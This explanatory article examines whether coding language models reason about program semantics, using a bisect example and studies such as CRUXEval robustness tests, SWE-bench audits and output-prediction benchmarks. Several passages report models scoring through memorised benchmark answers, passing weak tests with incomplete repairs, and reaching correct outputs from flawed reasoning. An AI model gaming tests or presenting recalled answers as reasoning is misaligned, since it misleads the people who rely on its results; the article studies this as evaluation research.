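# Can coding models reason about code? Symbolic reasoning, consistent naming, and library and language invariants

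## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or symbol. Some of that text is source code, the text in which programmers write software, and many models get further training on code. Programmers now use these models for much of their routine work, but researchers disagree about how the models produce their results. Some think they work out what a program does from the rules of its language. Others think they continue familiar patterns, which are usually good ones. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, call the question open. It is hard to settle partly because "understanding code" covers several abilities, and a model can have one without the others. These include predicting a single run of a program, identifying what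 is true of every run, and meeting the conditions under which a borrowed piece of code works.

### Code as text and code as rules

Computers execute code, and other programmers have to understand it before they can change it. For the computer, code is a formal object, and the language definition fixes exactly what each construct does. A program's semantics is what it does when run, as fixed by those rules. Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* that swapping two arguments of a function can drastically change a program's meaning, while names and most formatting have no effect on it.

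Code is a form of communication between people, and people repeat themselves. In *On the Naturalness of Software*, Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) measured this repetition with an n-gram model, which estimates the next token (a word, number or symbol) from how often it followed the previous few tokens in a collection of existing text. They reported cross-entropy, which is roughly how hard each new token is to predict, on average, in bits; one bit less means half as many plausible candidates. For English, cross-entropy started at about 10 bits and levelled off a little under 8 as the model took in more context. For ten Java projects it was far lower, in some cases under 2 bits. Java's smaller grammar does not fully explain the difference. A model built from one project always did better on held-back parts of that project than on the other nine, so much of the regularity comes from the habits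 of particular projects. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) gives a gap of 2 to 5 bits between code and natural language, across five programming languages and three natural ones.

An n-gram model is a table of which tokens tend to follow which, and it does not represent what a program does. It can still complete "for(i=0;i<10" because nearly everyone finishes that line the same way. Likely code also tends to be right. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) found that language models assign significantly lower probability to buggy code. So a model can write a good deal of correct code by pattern-based generation, which means producing code that is statistically likely in the context, whether or not it fits the program's rules.

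*Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2021) describes an early neural network that wrote C code with matched brackets, proper spacing and very few syntax errors, but used variable names inconsistently and referred to variables that did not exist. It also produced a mathematical text that opened a proof but closed a lemma. In both outputs, passages that looked right on their own were inconsistent with distant ones.

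A model that predicts code well enough may instead learn the rules, since the rules help make the next token predictable. Jin and Rinard (2023) tested this on a small scale in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a model from scratch on 500,000 random programs in a simplified version of the teaching language Karel, with five commands that steer a robot around a grid. Each program came after five pairs of grids showing the world before and after the run, but the training text never included the states in between. The trained model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new specifications. Jin and Rinard then trained small classifiers on the model's internal activity to recover the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle blocked it partway through the program. The best classifier was 82.3% accurate, and accuracy rose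 as the model got better at writing correct programs. To check whether the classifier was working out these states itself from a record of the commands, they trained others on the same activity to recover the states that the commands would produce if their meanings were changed, and those did worse.

So next-token training can produce something that tracks the rules. But the programs had no loops or conditions, and the result is little evidence of how far a commercial model, trained on code of every kind, relies on such a representation when it answers. The dispute is about symbolic reasoning, which means deriving a conclusion about a program by applying its rules step by step, so that the answer depends on structure and not on familiar wording. A model could do some of this and some pattern-matching in the same answer.

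### Coding-optimised models

A coding-optimised model is a language model with extra training for programming. Its developers put more code into its training data, fine-tune it on worked programming tasks, or apply reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model towards attempts that earn a reward, here usually for passing tests. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes all of these: further next-token training on trillions of tokens, including about 600 billion from whole projects rather than single files, then fine-tuning on verified work sessions, then learning from the results of running code. The team created roughly 800,000 tasks with checkable answers by planting bugs in working projects. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) names the shortage of environments where a model's work can be checked, more than model size,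 as the main limit on ability.

Coding models used to be separate products, but the term now describes a kind of training more than a kind of product. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 system card* (2025) presents GPT-5-Codex as a version of GPT-5 that the company optimised for coding, using reinforcement learning on real tasks. By March 2026, OpenAI had merged its coding line into its general model GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use*.

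The term "coding model" overlaps with two others. A reasoning model is one whose training leads it to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools such as a file editor, an interpreter (the program that runs code) and a test runner.

### A function with two faults

A short Python function can illustrate the abilities in question. It is meant to find the lowest price in a list that is no lower than a given floor.

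```python
from bisect import bisect_left

def cheapest_at_least(prices, floor):
    i = bisect_left(prices, floor)
    return prices[i]
```

The first line of the body calls a library function, `bisect_left`, to find a position in the list, and stores that position as `i`. A library is ready-made code that other programs can call. The second line returns the price at position `i`. Python counts positions from 0, so in [3, 5, 9] the price 3 is at position 0 and 9 is at position 2.

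| prices | floor | i | What the function does | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 5, 9] | 4 | 1 | returns 5 | 5 |
| [3, 1, 9, 5] | 4 | 2 | returns 9 | 5 |
| [3, 5, 9] | 10 | 3 | stops with an IndexError | no such price |

`bisect_left` searches a list by repeatedly halving it. With [3, 5, 9] and a floor of 4, it looks at the middle price, 5, which is not below 4, so it keeps only the prices to the left. There it finds 3, which is below 4, so it returns the position just after it, 1. An execution trace is a step-by-step record like this, showing which lines ran and what each variable held. Output prediction means stating what a program returns on a given input without running it, and anyone who can produce the trace can do it.

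On the unsorted list, the same procedure gives a wrong answer without raising an error. The search looks first at position 2, finds 9, and continues only to the left, which excludes the 5 it should have found. It then looks at 1, which is below 4, and settles on position 2, so the function returns 9. The name `cheapest_at_least` suggests that the output is 5, and only following the rules gives 9. A name that a programmer chooses for a variable, function, class or module is called an identifier. A model that has learned what functions with such names usually do has a prior, an expectation learned in training, which is wrong in this case. Its expectation that + means addition is also a prior.

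A binding is the link between an identifier and the value or definition it refers to at a given point in a program. Renaming `floor` to `minimum` in both places where it occurs does not change how the function behaves. This is called consistent renaming, or alpha-renaming. If only the first occurrence is renamed, the second has nothing to refer to, and Python stops with an error. Worse, if something else in the file is named `floor`, the function uses that instead.

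The wrong answer on the unsorted list is, in a sense, the caller's fault. A library contract is what a library requires of its caller and guarantees in return. It covers which functions exist, what arguments they take, what must be true before a call, and the order in which to call them. The documentation for Python's `bisect` module, which contains `bisect_left`, describes the returned position as suitable for inserting a new item "assuming that *a* is already sorted", where `a` is the list. The function does not check that the list is sorted, and the text of `cheapest_at_least` does not mention sorting, so a reader has to know the contract or look it up.

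The IndexError has a different cause. A floor of 10 exceeds every price, so `bisect_left` correctly returns 3, the position where 10 would go at the end of the list. But the list has no item at position 3. The documentation's recipe for the same lookup first checks that `i` differs from the length of the list, and `cheapest_at_least` lacks that check. An invariant is a condition that must stay true throughout a program's run, or every time the program reaches a certain point. Here, the invariant is that `i` must be a valid position whenever the program reaches `prices[i]`. If a shop's software keeps one price list for years, "the list is sorted" is also an invariant, and all code that adds a price has to preserve it.

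Tracing alone isn't enough to find these faults, because each trace covers one input and the useful conclusion covers all of them. Here, that conclusion is that on a sorted list, the function fails exactly when no price reaches the floor. Static analysis establishes such facts from a program's text, without running it. *CodeSense* (Roy, Chen and colleagues, 2025) relates the difference between tracing and this kind of reasoning to two branches of programming-language theory: operational semantics, which models execution step by step, and axiomatic semantics, which describes programs by logical statements that are true of them. An agent with an interpreter can run the function on any single input instead of tracing it, but it still has to think of trying an unsorted list.

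### Why passing tests does not settle it

The usual way to grade a coding model is to run its code against tests. A test is one input with an expected result, so a set of tests samples a program's behaviour. `cheapest_at_least` passes the test in the first row of the table, and many others with sorted lists and modest floors. A version that calls `bisect_right`, which returns the position after any equal items, would also pass that test and many others. The two versions differ only when the floor equals a price in the list. With [3, 5, 9] and a floor of 5, the original returns 5 and the other returns 9.

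A second difficulty with familiar tasks is contamination, the presence of benchmark problems or answers in a model's training data. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a 2024 comparison by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of small programming exercises. Performance differed by 32 to 62.5% between the exercises most like the training data and those least like it. The similar exercises may also be easier, so recall may not explain the whole gap.

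The most prominent benchmark affected was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024 and that became the standard score in model launches. Each task gives the model a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code as it stood before the repair. The model writes a change, which must make certain hidden tests go from failing to passing while others keep passing. OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why. The best result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures.

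OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found material flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description never mentioned, so correct solutions failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description had not asked for, and the other 5.1% had assorted defects. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole set, because the audit covered hard tasks rather than a random sample. It does mean that at least 82 or so of the 500 tasks, about 16%, are flawed.

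To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. In one case, Gemini needed only the task's identification number. The audit does not report what share of the 500 tasks each model had memorised. The two faults can also compound each other, as a task from the web framework Django shows. Its tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. This was one of 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved although the auditors considered them almost impossible. On such a task, a model with better reasoning but no memory of the project would score lower.

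OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. By then the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. This time some of the faults raised scores, because tests that covered too little of the requested feature let incomplete repairs pass. Human reviewers judged this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and an automated review put the figure at 4.1%. Because the errors go in both directions, the score is neither an upper nor a lower bound on what the models can do.

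Better tests would help, but they would still measure only how well a model writes code, and a model that writes correct code may not be able to say what it does. In *Can Large Language Models Reason About Code?*, Liu, Ibrahimzada and colleagues (2024) show GPT-3.5 writing a correct function and then misreporting how a given input turns into its output. Across ten models and 5,395 programs, they found that ranking models by tests passed could give a very different order from ranking them by how well they traced a program's execution. Those models are long out of date, but the distinction still holds. Reinforcement learning has made it more important, because where passing tests is the reward in training, a high pass rate shows first of all that the training worked.

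### What would count as evidence

Researchers can't check whether a model applies a rule as directly as they can check a line of a proof, and the model's written explanation may not match how it reached the answer. The practical approach is to change the question and see whether the answer changes when it should. If a model works from the rules, it should perform just as well after any change that is irrelevant under those rules, and its answers should change correctly when the rules themselves change.

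Invariance is the requirement that a model's answer stay the same after a behaviour-preserving change, which is an edit that alters a program's text but not what it does. Rewriting a `for` loop as a `while` loop is one such change. Renaming is another. If the example function is renamed `dearest_below`, it still returns 5 for [3, 5, 9] with a floor of 4. Spiess and colleagues similarly define robustness as predicting a program's output correctly and consistently across variations that preserve its semantics. To create these variations, they swapped operands, exchanged blocks of code, converted loops and inserted lines that never take effect, then ran each program again to confirm that its output was the same. Results from tests of this kind are mixed. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) reports that, in tests with the ReCode suite, models generated code less reliably after changes to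 names, syntax and formatting, but that another group found that models which fill in masked code kept their predictive ability after renaming and reordering.

Sensitivity means that a model's answer changes when the correct answer does. Replacing `bisect_left` with `bisect_right` changes a few letters and, for a floor of 5, changes the result from 5 to 9. A stricter version changes the language and leaves the program as it is. Suppose square brackets counted from 1 and `bisect_left` returned the same number as before. Then `prices[1]` would be the first price, and the function in the first row of the table would return 3. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds a benchmark on this idea by giving models a small C-like language along with its formal rules, and in one variant it swaps the meanings of + and −. A model that relies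 on the usual meaning of + will give the old answer.

Neither requirement is a strong test of reasoning on its own. A model that had memorised "5" for this function would still give the same answer after renaming, and a model that changed its answer whenever the text looked unusual would appear sensitive to changes in the program. Meeting both requirements by recall is hard, and newly altered programs are also unlikely to be in any model's training data.

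Success on the altered programs is still only partial evidence of reasoning, because they are a sample, just as the tests were. A drop in accuracy could mean that the model ignored the new rule, or that it followed the rule but made mistakes applying it. Unfamiliar symbols can take more tokens to write, long traces leave more room for slips, and a competent programmer told that + now subtracts would also make mistakes for a while. The wrong answers help to separate the two explanations, since a model that consistently returns exactly what the old rule would have given is ignoring the new one.

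## Predicting what a program returns on a given input

Output prediction is the simplest test of whether a model can follow a program's semantics, because running the program gives the correct answer and no grader has to judge the response. Programmers do much the same thing when they work out what a failing program did with the input that broke it.

Anyone predicting what `cheapest_at_least` returns on the unsorted list [3, 1, 9, 5] with a floor of 4 has to reproduce the halving search of `bisect_left` from memory, because its code is not in the function. The search keeps two positions, low and high, that bound the part of the list left to search. While low is less than high, it looks at the position halfway between them, rounding down. If the price there is below the floor, low moves to the position just after it. Otherwise high moves to the middle position. When low and high meet, `bisect_left`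 returns that position.

| Step | low | high | middle | Price there | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 9 | not below 4, so high becomes 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | below 4, so low becomes 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | – | – | low and high have met, so the search returns 2 |

The function then returns the 9 at position 2. Each step depends on the one before, so an early mistake carries through to the end. If a model keeps the wrong half of the list at step 1 and moves low to 3, it will then read the 5, end at position 3 and answer 5, which is also what it would guess from the function's name. On the sorted list [3, 5, 9], guessing and tracing both give 5, which is correct, so a right answer there is no evidence that the model traced the code.

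### CRUXEval

Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) made *CRUXEval*, which became the standard benchmark for this task. They had Code Llama 34B, a coding model from Meta, write about 102,000 short Python functions, each built around one of 69 standard operations on strings, dictionaries and lists, along with inputs to run them on. To avoid testing arithmetic or memory more than understanding, they removed functions that imported other code, used fractional numbers, combined two large numbers or ran for more than two seconds. From the rest they drew 800 functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input and its output. A good programmer should need about a minute for each, without taking notes. The benchmark also has a reverse task, input prediction, in which the model is given an output and can answer with any input that produces it.

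GPT-4, the best of the 20 models Gu and colleagues tested, got 63% of the outputs right when it answered at once and about 82% when it wrote out its steps first. Some of its errors were on very short functions. One function consists of a single call, `str.removeprefix(prefix, s)`, which strips the second string from the front of the first. With "hymi" first and "hymifulhxhzpnyihyf" second, there is nothing to strip, so the result is "hymi". GPT-4 instead stripped the first string from the second and answered "fulhxhzpnyihyf". Gu and colleagues suspect that the variable name `prefix` misled it. Another function returns "Half Life" for a number between 0 and 1000 that is not 6174, and "Not found" for anything else. Given 6173, GPT-4 consistently answered "Half Life" instead of "Not found".

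By the end of 2025, models had nearly reached the benchmark's maximum score. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 99% when Spiess and colleagues tested them. But the benchmark has only one input per function, and its answers have been public since January 2024. OpenAI's reference page, *GPT-5.2*, lists 31 August 2025 as the end of the model's training knowledge, so a score of 99% could include a good deal of recall. *CRUXEval-X* (2024) extends the tasks to 19 programming languages, often with longer programs than the Python originals (22 lines on average in Java, about 36 in Go).

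### New inputs for the same functions

Spiess and colleagues tested this by changing each original input while keeping its type, so that a list stayed a list, then running the function and recording the new result. For 684 of the 800 functions, they obtained ten distinct new inputs on which the function ran normally. Fourteen models then predicted the output for the original input and all ten new ones. Eleven were small open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The other three were GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

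Average accuracy can hide a model that gets a function right for some inputs and wrong for others, although the same few lines govern them all. Spiess and colleagues therefore added a stricter measure, program-level strict robustness (PSR):

$$\mathrm{PSR} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\;\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(p, x_{p,i}) = y_{p,i}\big]$$

Here P is the set of programs and n is the number of new inputs for each, which is ten. The model's prediction for program p on its i-th input is f(p, x), and y is the true output. The bracketed term is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The product of the ten terms is 1 only if all ten predictions are correct, so PSR is the share of programs for which the model predicts every output correctly.

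A separate test kept the original inputs and changed the code. One version applied the rewrites described earlier, such as swapped operands and converted loops. The other replaced every name with one drawn at random from 50 popular Python projects, so the new names looked ordinary but were unrelated to the function. The table gives the results, in percent, for the three proprietary models and for NVIDIA's Nemotron 14B, the small model that did best on the original inputs.

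| Model | Original inputs | New inputs | All ten new inputs right (PSR) | Rewritten code | Renamed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1 | 79.6 | 56.1 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8 | 96.6 | 82.8 | 87.9 | 93.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1 | 99.4 | 97.2 | 95.8 | 98.4 |
| Nemotron 14B | 67.3 | 65.1 | 33.5 | 57.9 | 66.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro's score barely changed, while GPT-5.2 lost about 20 points on new inputs and 23 on changed code. The small models lost only about one point on average on new inputs, but they started from scores between 12% and 67%, and a model that is usually wrong can still have a stable score.

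For a single prediction, the figure to compare with the 99% is GPT-5.2's 80%, not its 56% PSR, which is the share of programs where it got all ten inputs right. PSR also helps show how the errors were distributed. If they had fallen at random across the programs, a model that is right 79.6% of the time would have got all ten inputs right on only about 10% of programs, not 56%. GPT-5.2's errors were therefore concentrated in particular functions, as one would expect if it could work out some functions reliably and others hardly at all.

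### Why GPT-5.2 fell

Surprisingly, GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and cheaper model, did better on new inputs than the flagship released four months later. Spiess and colleagues suggest that Nano is a quantised copy of GPT-5, with its parameters stored at lower precision. Earlier research has found that quantisation can keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. Spiess and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it would not explain why Gemini 3 Pro held up best.

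The reasoning settings offer a simpler explanation. Spiess and colleagues used each company's defaults, because developers often do. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.2*, that model's default reasoning effort is "none", so it writes no hidden reasoning before answering. The default is medium for GPT-5 Nano, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*, and high for Gemini 3 Pro, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*. The test prompt also told the models to output only the answer. GPT-5.2 therefore had to give the result without writing out any steps, while the other two could work through the code first.

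Reasoning effort has a large effect on accuracy. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), a benchmark from October, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, answered 74.8% of the questions correctly with high reasoning effort and 25.2% with minimal effort. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 63.8% correctly with reasoning and 8.6% without.

If GPT-5.2 was answering without reasoning, 76 to 80% is about what one would expect from a strong model on short functions, and its 99% on the original inputs needs explaining. Spiess and colleagues also reworded the prompt to improve the models' handling of errors. They added instructions to track types and report exceptions, and changed one of the two worked examples. With the same functions and inputs, GPT-5.2's score on the original inputs fell from 99.1% to 76.2%. It scored 76.0% on the new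 inputs, leaving almost no gap between the two. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly higher on the original inputs than they had with the first prompt.

Memorisation would fit this pattern. Rewriting the code, renaming its variables and rewording the prompt each brought GPT-5.2 down to about 76%, as if that were its real level and something about the published text had raised its score. But a model that had memorised the answer for a function and input should still give it when the instructions change, so the explanation works only if GPT-5.2 depended on the whole published prompt, including its examples. Part of the loss also came from the new prompt, which primed GPT-5.2 to predict exceptions. In about 4% of the cases it had previously got right, it now predicted an exception that did not occur. Spiess and colleagues could not explain the remaining errors. Memorisation is the most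 likely reason for the 99% score, but nobody has shown it directly, for example by asking the model to complete CRUXEval functions from their first lines.

The study is good evidence of how GPT-5.2 performs at its default settings, but only weak evidence that frontier models are brittle when they reason before answering, since performance dropped far less for the two that did.

### Runs that end in an error

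Some of the altered inputs made a function crash or loop forever. Spiess and colleagues kept these 834 runs for a separate test, in which the right answer is the name of an exception, Python's term for an error that stops a program. For `cheapest_at_least` on [3, 5, 9] with a floor of 10, the right answer would be IndexError.

With the original CRUXEval prompt, GPT-5.2 named the right exception in 15% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 49% and GPT-5 Nano in 72%. The prompt asks the model to fill in a missing value, "even if the function is incorrect or incomplete", and never mentions errors. A model that takes this literally will supply a plausible value even when the function crashes and returns nothing. When the researchers added an instruction to report exceptions and an example of one, accuracy rose to 81% for GPT-5.2, 98% for Gemini 3 Pro and 88% for GPT-5 Nano. Most of the failures came from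 how the models interpreted the prompt. They still matter, because a programmer who asks what a function returns may not suspect that it crashes.

Detection also varied by type of error. With the original prompt, GPT-5.2 caught 83% of KeyErrors, which occur when a program looks up a dictionary entry that does not exist. It caught only 5% of TypeErrors, which occur when an operation receives the wrong kind of value, such as a number where it needs a list. TypeErrors were the most common, making up 358 of the 834 cases. Telling the models to pay attention to types raised Gemini 3 Pro's overall score to 82% but left GPT-5.2 at 16%. Merely mentioning exceptions helped all three models more, even with TypeErrors.

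### The number of decisions in a run

A longer run gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Spiess and colleagues measured a run's length by the number of decisions, counting each turn of a loop and each condition the program checks. The loop inside `bisect_left` has two decisions per turn, whether to continue and which half to keep, so the search in the table above involves four. Averaged over all 14 models, accuracy was 58.5% for runs with at most one decision, 45.2% for runs with five and 33.7% for runs with more than 27.

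The decline was uneven, with a slight recovery between 5 and 15 decisions, and the overall correlation was weak. Most of the 14 models were small, so the averages mainly describe small models. Gemini 3 Pro's correct predictions, by contrast, tended to involve more decisions than its wrong ones. It made so few errors that a handful of awkward short functions could produce that result.

### Right answers from wrong working

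All of these scores count only the final answer. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, had models explain their predictions and experts read the explanations. They tested six models with at most 8 billion parameters, five of them trained for coding, on 479 contest programs from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. For Meta's general-purpose Llama 3.2, 61% of the correct predictions were based on flawed reasoning, compared with about 50% for Mistral's model, 42% for IBM's GraniteCode, 16% for SemCoder (a research model trained to narrate what code does as it runs) and 13% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder.

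In one of their examples, a function adds numbers to a set while the set has fewer than n members, then returns the sum of its members. The set starts with only the number 1, and n is 1, so the loop should never run and the function should return 1. Qwen2.5-Coder correctly noted that the set starts with one member, but it still traced one pass through the loop and answered 3. When told this was wrong, it rechecked the condition and answered 1. After the researchers renamed the set from `arr` to `eAJMfVcq`, Qwen2.5-Coder and SemCoder both failed, although SemCoder had solved the original on its first attempt.

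Renaming and four other behaviour-preserving changes lowered the models' accuracy across the whole benchmark by at most 8 points, but the models did not keep solving the same programs. Qwen2.5-Coder solved 62% of the original programs and 93% in at least one version, so many of its successes depended on which version it saw. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska take this as a lack of semantic understanding. Some of the increase would come from extra attempts alone, since a program counted as solved if any version of it succeeded. Four of the models could also try up to five times per version and were told after each wrong answer that it was wrong. These models are small and old, and the exact percentages matter less now than the warning that a correct output can come from a faulty trace.

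### Reasoning forwards and backwards

Reversing the question is another way to check a model's understanding. *The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026) combines two tasks for each of 445 Python programs. In the forward task, the model lists exactly which lines run on a given input. In the backward task, it changes that input so that the program takes a branch it had skipped. Suppose `cheapest_at_least` had the check it lacks and returned a special value when `i` equals the length of the list. Given [3, 5, 9] and a floor of 4, the forward answer would leave out the line that returns the special value. The backward answer would be any change to the input that makes that line run, such as raising the floor to 10.

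Hasanov and colleagues took the programs from CRUXEval, HumanEval and PythonSaga, in order of increasing difficulty. PythonSaga's programs have deeper nesting and recursion. Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's mid-2025 model, did best of the 13 models in most comparisons. These are its scores, in percent, with one attempt per task.

| Programs from | Which lines run | Input that reaches the branch | Both right |
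|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval | 91.9 | 94.3 | 87.6 |
| HumanEval | 83.0 | 84.0 | 69.0 |
| PythonSaga | 59.6 | 91.5 | 55.3 |

On the hardest programs, the backward task was much easier than the forward one. That makes sense, because many inputs may reach a given branch and the model needs to find only one, while one extra or missing line makes the forward answer wrong. Other models' scores fell further. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, got both tasks right for 51% of the CRUXEval programs and 4.3% of the PythonSaga ones.

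Hasanov and colleagues argue that the joint score measures understanding better than either task alone, because a model that grasps how a program works should be able to reason in both directions. But if success on one task had no connection with success on the other, Claude Sonnet 4 would get both right on about 87% of the CRUXEval programs, 70% of the HumanEval ones and 55% of the PythonSaga ones, which almost exactly matches its actual joint scores. The same calculation comes close for GPT-5 Mini and Grok 4. So within each collection, these models were hardly more likely to find the right change of input for a program they had traced correctly than for one they had not. Either the two tasks draw on separate skills, or the better models' errors are mostly incidental slips that could happen on any program. Neither explanation fits well with the idea that the joint score measures a single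 understanding.

### Code from real projects

Small exercises leave out much of what makes working software hard to follow, especially calls to other code. For *CodeSense*, Roy and colleagues collected functions from 744 open-source projects in Python, C and Java, ran them and logged the values at each statement. They then tested 14 models from 2024 and 2025 on whole functions, blocks of one to three statements, and single statements.

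Models scored low even on tiny pieces of code. Given one statement and its input values, no model reached 50% in Python, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini stayed below 30% in C. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model overall, got about 20% right on three Python statements in a row. When asked to find an input that produces a given output, it got about 12% right on small functions.

Models had the most trouble with arithmetic and calls to library functions. Adding the library functions' definitions to the prompt did not help much, which suggests that the models had difficulty applying the information as well as recalling it. Models were better at predicting how many times a loop would run than the values of its variables afterwards. The number of iterations is often visible in the code, as in `for i in range(100)`, while the final values usually have to be worked out. Yes-or-no questions, such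 as whether a program takes a given branch, were easier still, though some open-weight models did worse than chance on them.

Roy and colleagues also defined ranges of values and had models name the range instead of the exact number. The definitions alone did not help, but with three worked examples every model did better than on exact values. A range is sometimes all a programmer needs. For example, a tester trying to reach a dangerous line may be able to use any input between 100 and 150.

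All of these models are well out of date, and most answered without a long chain of reasoning, so the percentages do not describe current systems. But the difficulties seem to persist, since models in newer tests still have trouble with library calls and the values inside loops.

### Output prediction in late 2026

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* covers longer runs and values inside loops. It uses 400 cases built from 371 Python and C++ programs. Most cases use solutions to hard programming-contest problems, and the rest include 30 textbook algorithms and 30 inputs for one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. Models had no tools and could not run code.

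Each case contains four questions about one program. Two ask for the final output, one on an input that leads to a short run and the other on an input that leads to a longer run. The other two ask for the values of several variables in the longer run, one partway through a loop and the other just after it ends. For instance, one program reads a string of 0s and 1s and updates a few counters for each character. It returns 9 on the short input, which has 5 characters, and 251,502 on the long one, which is "01" repeated 501 times.

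The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and setting | Short run, output | Long run, output | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3, high reasoning | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, high reasoning | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
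| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |

Output prediction is close to solved for short runs of programs like these when the model reasons first. The weakest of the four reasoning models, with 27 billion parameters, scored 82% on much harder programs than those in CRUXEval. Without reasoning, the strongest model scored below 50%. The benchmark includes no model from Anthropic or Google, so its best scores are a minimum for what frontier models could do in autumn 2026.

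Longer runs are clearly harder to predict. Across the four reasoning settings, switching the Python programs from the short to the long input turned 339 correct answers into wrong ones and only 26 wrong answers into correct ones. But a longer input can also lead to different branches, larger numbers and a longer answer, so run length may not explain the whole drop. Run length and the amount of data the program held at each step did not clearly predict errors once the analysis accounted for the kind of question, the model and the programs' shared origins.

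The gap between outputs and variable values may be more informative about how models get their answers. Variable questions would score lower anyway, because they need several values right, while an output is often a single number. But a model can also reach an output without following every step. In the example with 0s and 1s, the running total is 2 after one "01", 6 after two and 12 after three, or 1 × 2, 2 × 3 and 3 × 4. After 501 repetitions it is 501 × 502, or 251,502. A model that spots the pattern can skip about a thousand steps. In the question about the middle of the loop, the program stops after 501 characters, which is 250 repetitions and an extra 0, so the formula no longer gives the answer directly. The total there is 250 × 251 plus 500 for the last character, or 63,250.

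Spotting the pattern is a good way to reason about a program, and arguably a better one than simulating it. A correct output therefore does not prove that a model tracked the variables, and the benchmark's scores cannot show which method a model used in a particular case.

GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning correctly answered 6 of the 120 questions about the NetworkX routine, and none of those 6 were about variable values. The other six settings, including three with high reasoning, answered none correctly. This is a single routine with a great many branches, so it is poor evidence about library code in general.

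## Facts that hold for every input: dependence, reachability and equivalence

Output prediction deals with one input at a time. Other claims cover infinitely many inputs, such as the claim that `cheapest_at_least` fails on a sorted list exactly when no price reaches the floor. Running the function can refute this claim by turning up a single counterexample, but it can't confirm it.

Reasoning about all runs is symbolic reasoning in a stricter sense than predicting an output, because the model has to work with values it does not know, using only the rules of the language. But many of these questions have a yes-or-no answer, and a guess is right about half the time, so one correct answer is weaker evidence than one correctly predicted output.

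### Four kinds of fact

Data dependence holds between two values when the program uses one to compute the other.

```python
net = 50
tax = net * 0.2
total = tax + 4
```

Here `tax` depends directly on `net`, and `total` depends on `net` through `tax`. Control dependence concerns whether a line runs at all.

```python
if total > 100:
    discount = 10
print(total)
```

The second line is control-dependent on the first, but the third is not, because it runs either way. Information flow covers both kinds of influence. Anyone who sees that `discount` is 10 learns that `total` exceeded 100, even though no arithmetic connects the two. Security analysts use information flow to work out whether untrusted input can affect a sensitive operation.

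Reachability is the question of whether any run can get to a given line.

```python
if n > 0:
    if n < 0:
        refund()
```

No number is both above and below zero, so `refund()` never runs. Compilers often use a looser definition of reachability. In the textbook definition that *ProGraML* (2020) uses, a statement is reachable if stepping from each statement to its possible successors can lead to it, so `refund()` is reachable. In the related notion of dominance, one statement dominates another if every path to the second passes through the first, so both conditions here dominate `refund()`.

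Two programs are equivalent if they behave identically on every input.

```python
def double(x): return x * 2
def twice(x): return x + x
def square(x): return x ** 2
```

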